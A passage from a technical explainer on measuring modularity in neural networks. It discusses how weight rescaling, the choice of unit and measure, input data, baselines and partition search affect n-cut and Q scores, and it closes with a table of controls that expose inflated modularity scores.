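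Normalization makes networks comparable, but the resulting scores depend partly on an arbitrary choice of length. With a length of 1 instead of √2, the same network would have an n-cut of 0.29 and a Q of 0.35. Two normalized scores are comparable only if the researchers used the same length.

Filan and colleagues applied this step only when training with the eigenvalue penalty, so the n-cuts of their other networks depend on the scales that training produced. Ordinary weight penalties favour particular scales. Among versions of the five-weight network with different values of c, the sum of squared weights is smallest at c = 0.84, where the n-cut is 0.35, and the sum of absolute weights is smallest at c = 0.71, where the n-cut is 0.29. An L2 or L1 penalty can therefore lower the n-cut without changing what the network computes. Before pruning, Filan and colleagues' MNIST networks had an n-cut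 of 10.02 without a penalty, 9.64 with L2 and 9.06 with L1, and some of that difference may come from rescaling.

Another way to avoid the problem is to multiply the weights along each route from an input to an output. The route from x1 through h2 to y2 has a strength of 1 both before the rescaling (1 × 1) and after it (0.1 × 10). The network has three such routes, all of strength 1, and one of them crosses the border in both versions. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) gives a more general reason to look at routes, arguing that structural modularity leads to functional modularity only when the multi-step paths through a network respect the module borders.

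### Where the disagreements come from

Rescaling explains only why structural scores conflict with each other. In the rest of the table, some values suggest two separate modules and others suggest one. Five choices account for these differences.

The choice of unit matters because a module made of neurons need not match one made of weights or directions. The neurons h1 and h2 share 0.5 bits, but the directions h1 and h2 − h1 share none, since h2 − h1 equals x2. These directions separate the inputs but not the outputs, because removing the h1 direction also subtracts x1 from h2, which damages both y1 and y2. The choice of unit is also why, in larger networks, Saha and colleagues found a double dissociation where an analysis of single neurons found none.

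Two measures can also relate the same neurons differently. Correlation and input sensitivity connect h1 and h2 because x1 drives both, while output sensitivity and the loss Hessian (with squared error) separate them because they feed different outputs. Lange and colleagues found that these two kinds of measure produced largely unrelated groups in networks trained on MNIST.

The input data affects every functional measure but no structural one. If x2 always equals x1, then h2 is always twice h1, and the two neurons share 1 bit of information. If x2 is always the opposite of x1, then h2 is always 1, and they share 0 bits. Q is 0.30 in all these cases. This is one reason Béna and Goodman's groups could fail to specialize when the two digits they received were often the same, even though Q was unchanged.

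How good a score is also depends on the baseline. An n-cut of 0.40 is good compared with 1, the value for a random division of an evenly connected graph into two groups, but ordinary compared with the 24 shuffled arrangements. The eigenvalue penalty of Filan and colleagues produced the same conflict between baselines in unpruned networks.

Finally, a search for the best partition can settle on an irrelevant one. If we add a third input and a third hidden neuron to the network, joined by a weight of 1 but connected to nothing else, the outputs don't change. But the best division into two groups now separates this pair from everything else, with an n-cut of 0, and the highest Q rises from 0.30 to 0.46. Masks and ablations of h1 and h2 would give the same results as before. Filan and colleagues retrained some of their networks because of this problem.

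### How to catch an inflated score

Each measure leaves out some aspect of a network, so a simple structure without real modules can score well. A score is evidence of modules only if it passes the control in the last column, and even then it does not prove that they exist.

| Measure | What it ignores | Trivial structure that inflates it | Control that exposes this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q on weights | Inputs, biases, signs, and how much information a connection carries | Few connections, or a division into early and late layers | Shuffle weights within each layer and repeat the search |
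| n-cut | The same, and how unequal the groups are | A few neurons cut off from the rest, or rescaled neurons | Count the connected pieces, and normalize incoming weights |
| Share of squared weight inside groups | Whether groups match from one layer to the next | One rescaled neuron, or several groups that each learn the whole task | Normalize weights, and ablate groups in a network trained without the penalty too |
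| Ablation importance | Which sub-task suffers, and backups elsewhere | A large group, or one in an early layer | Ablate random groups of the same size from the same layer |
| Double dissociation | Parts that both tasks need but that nobody ablated | Picking the most extreme of many lesions | Compare with many random lesions, on tasks of matched difficulty |
| Overlap of weight masks | Redundant copies of a function | Separate inputs and outputs for each task | Train masks on an untrained network, and repeat the deletion in hidden layers only |
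| Correlation between neurons | What the neurons do to the output | Neurons that copy each other | Ablate the members of a group one at a time, and compare with an untrained network |
| Loss Hessian | What drives the neurons | Outputs that the loss scores separately | Compute it for an untrained network with the same loss |
| Interventional information | Effects that cancel out on average | Neurons that never fire, or groups of one neuron | Remove silent neurons, and compare groups of equal size |
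| Dissociation of subspaces | Whether single neurons are specialized | A map flexible enough to separate any two signals a linear readout can recover | Use random maps with the same stretching, shuffled labels and an untrained network |
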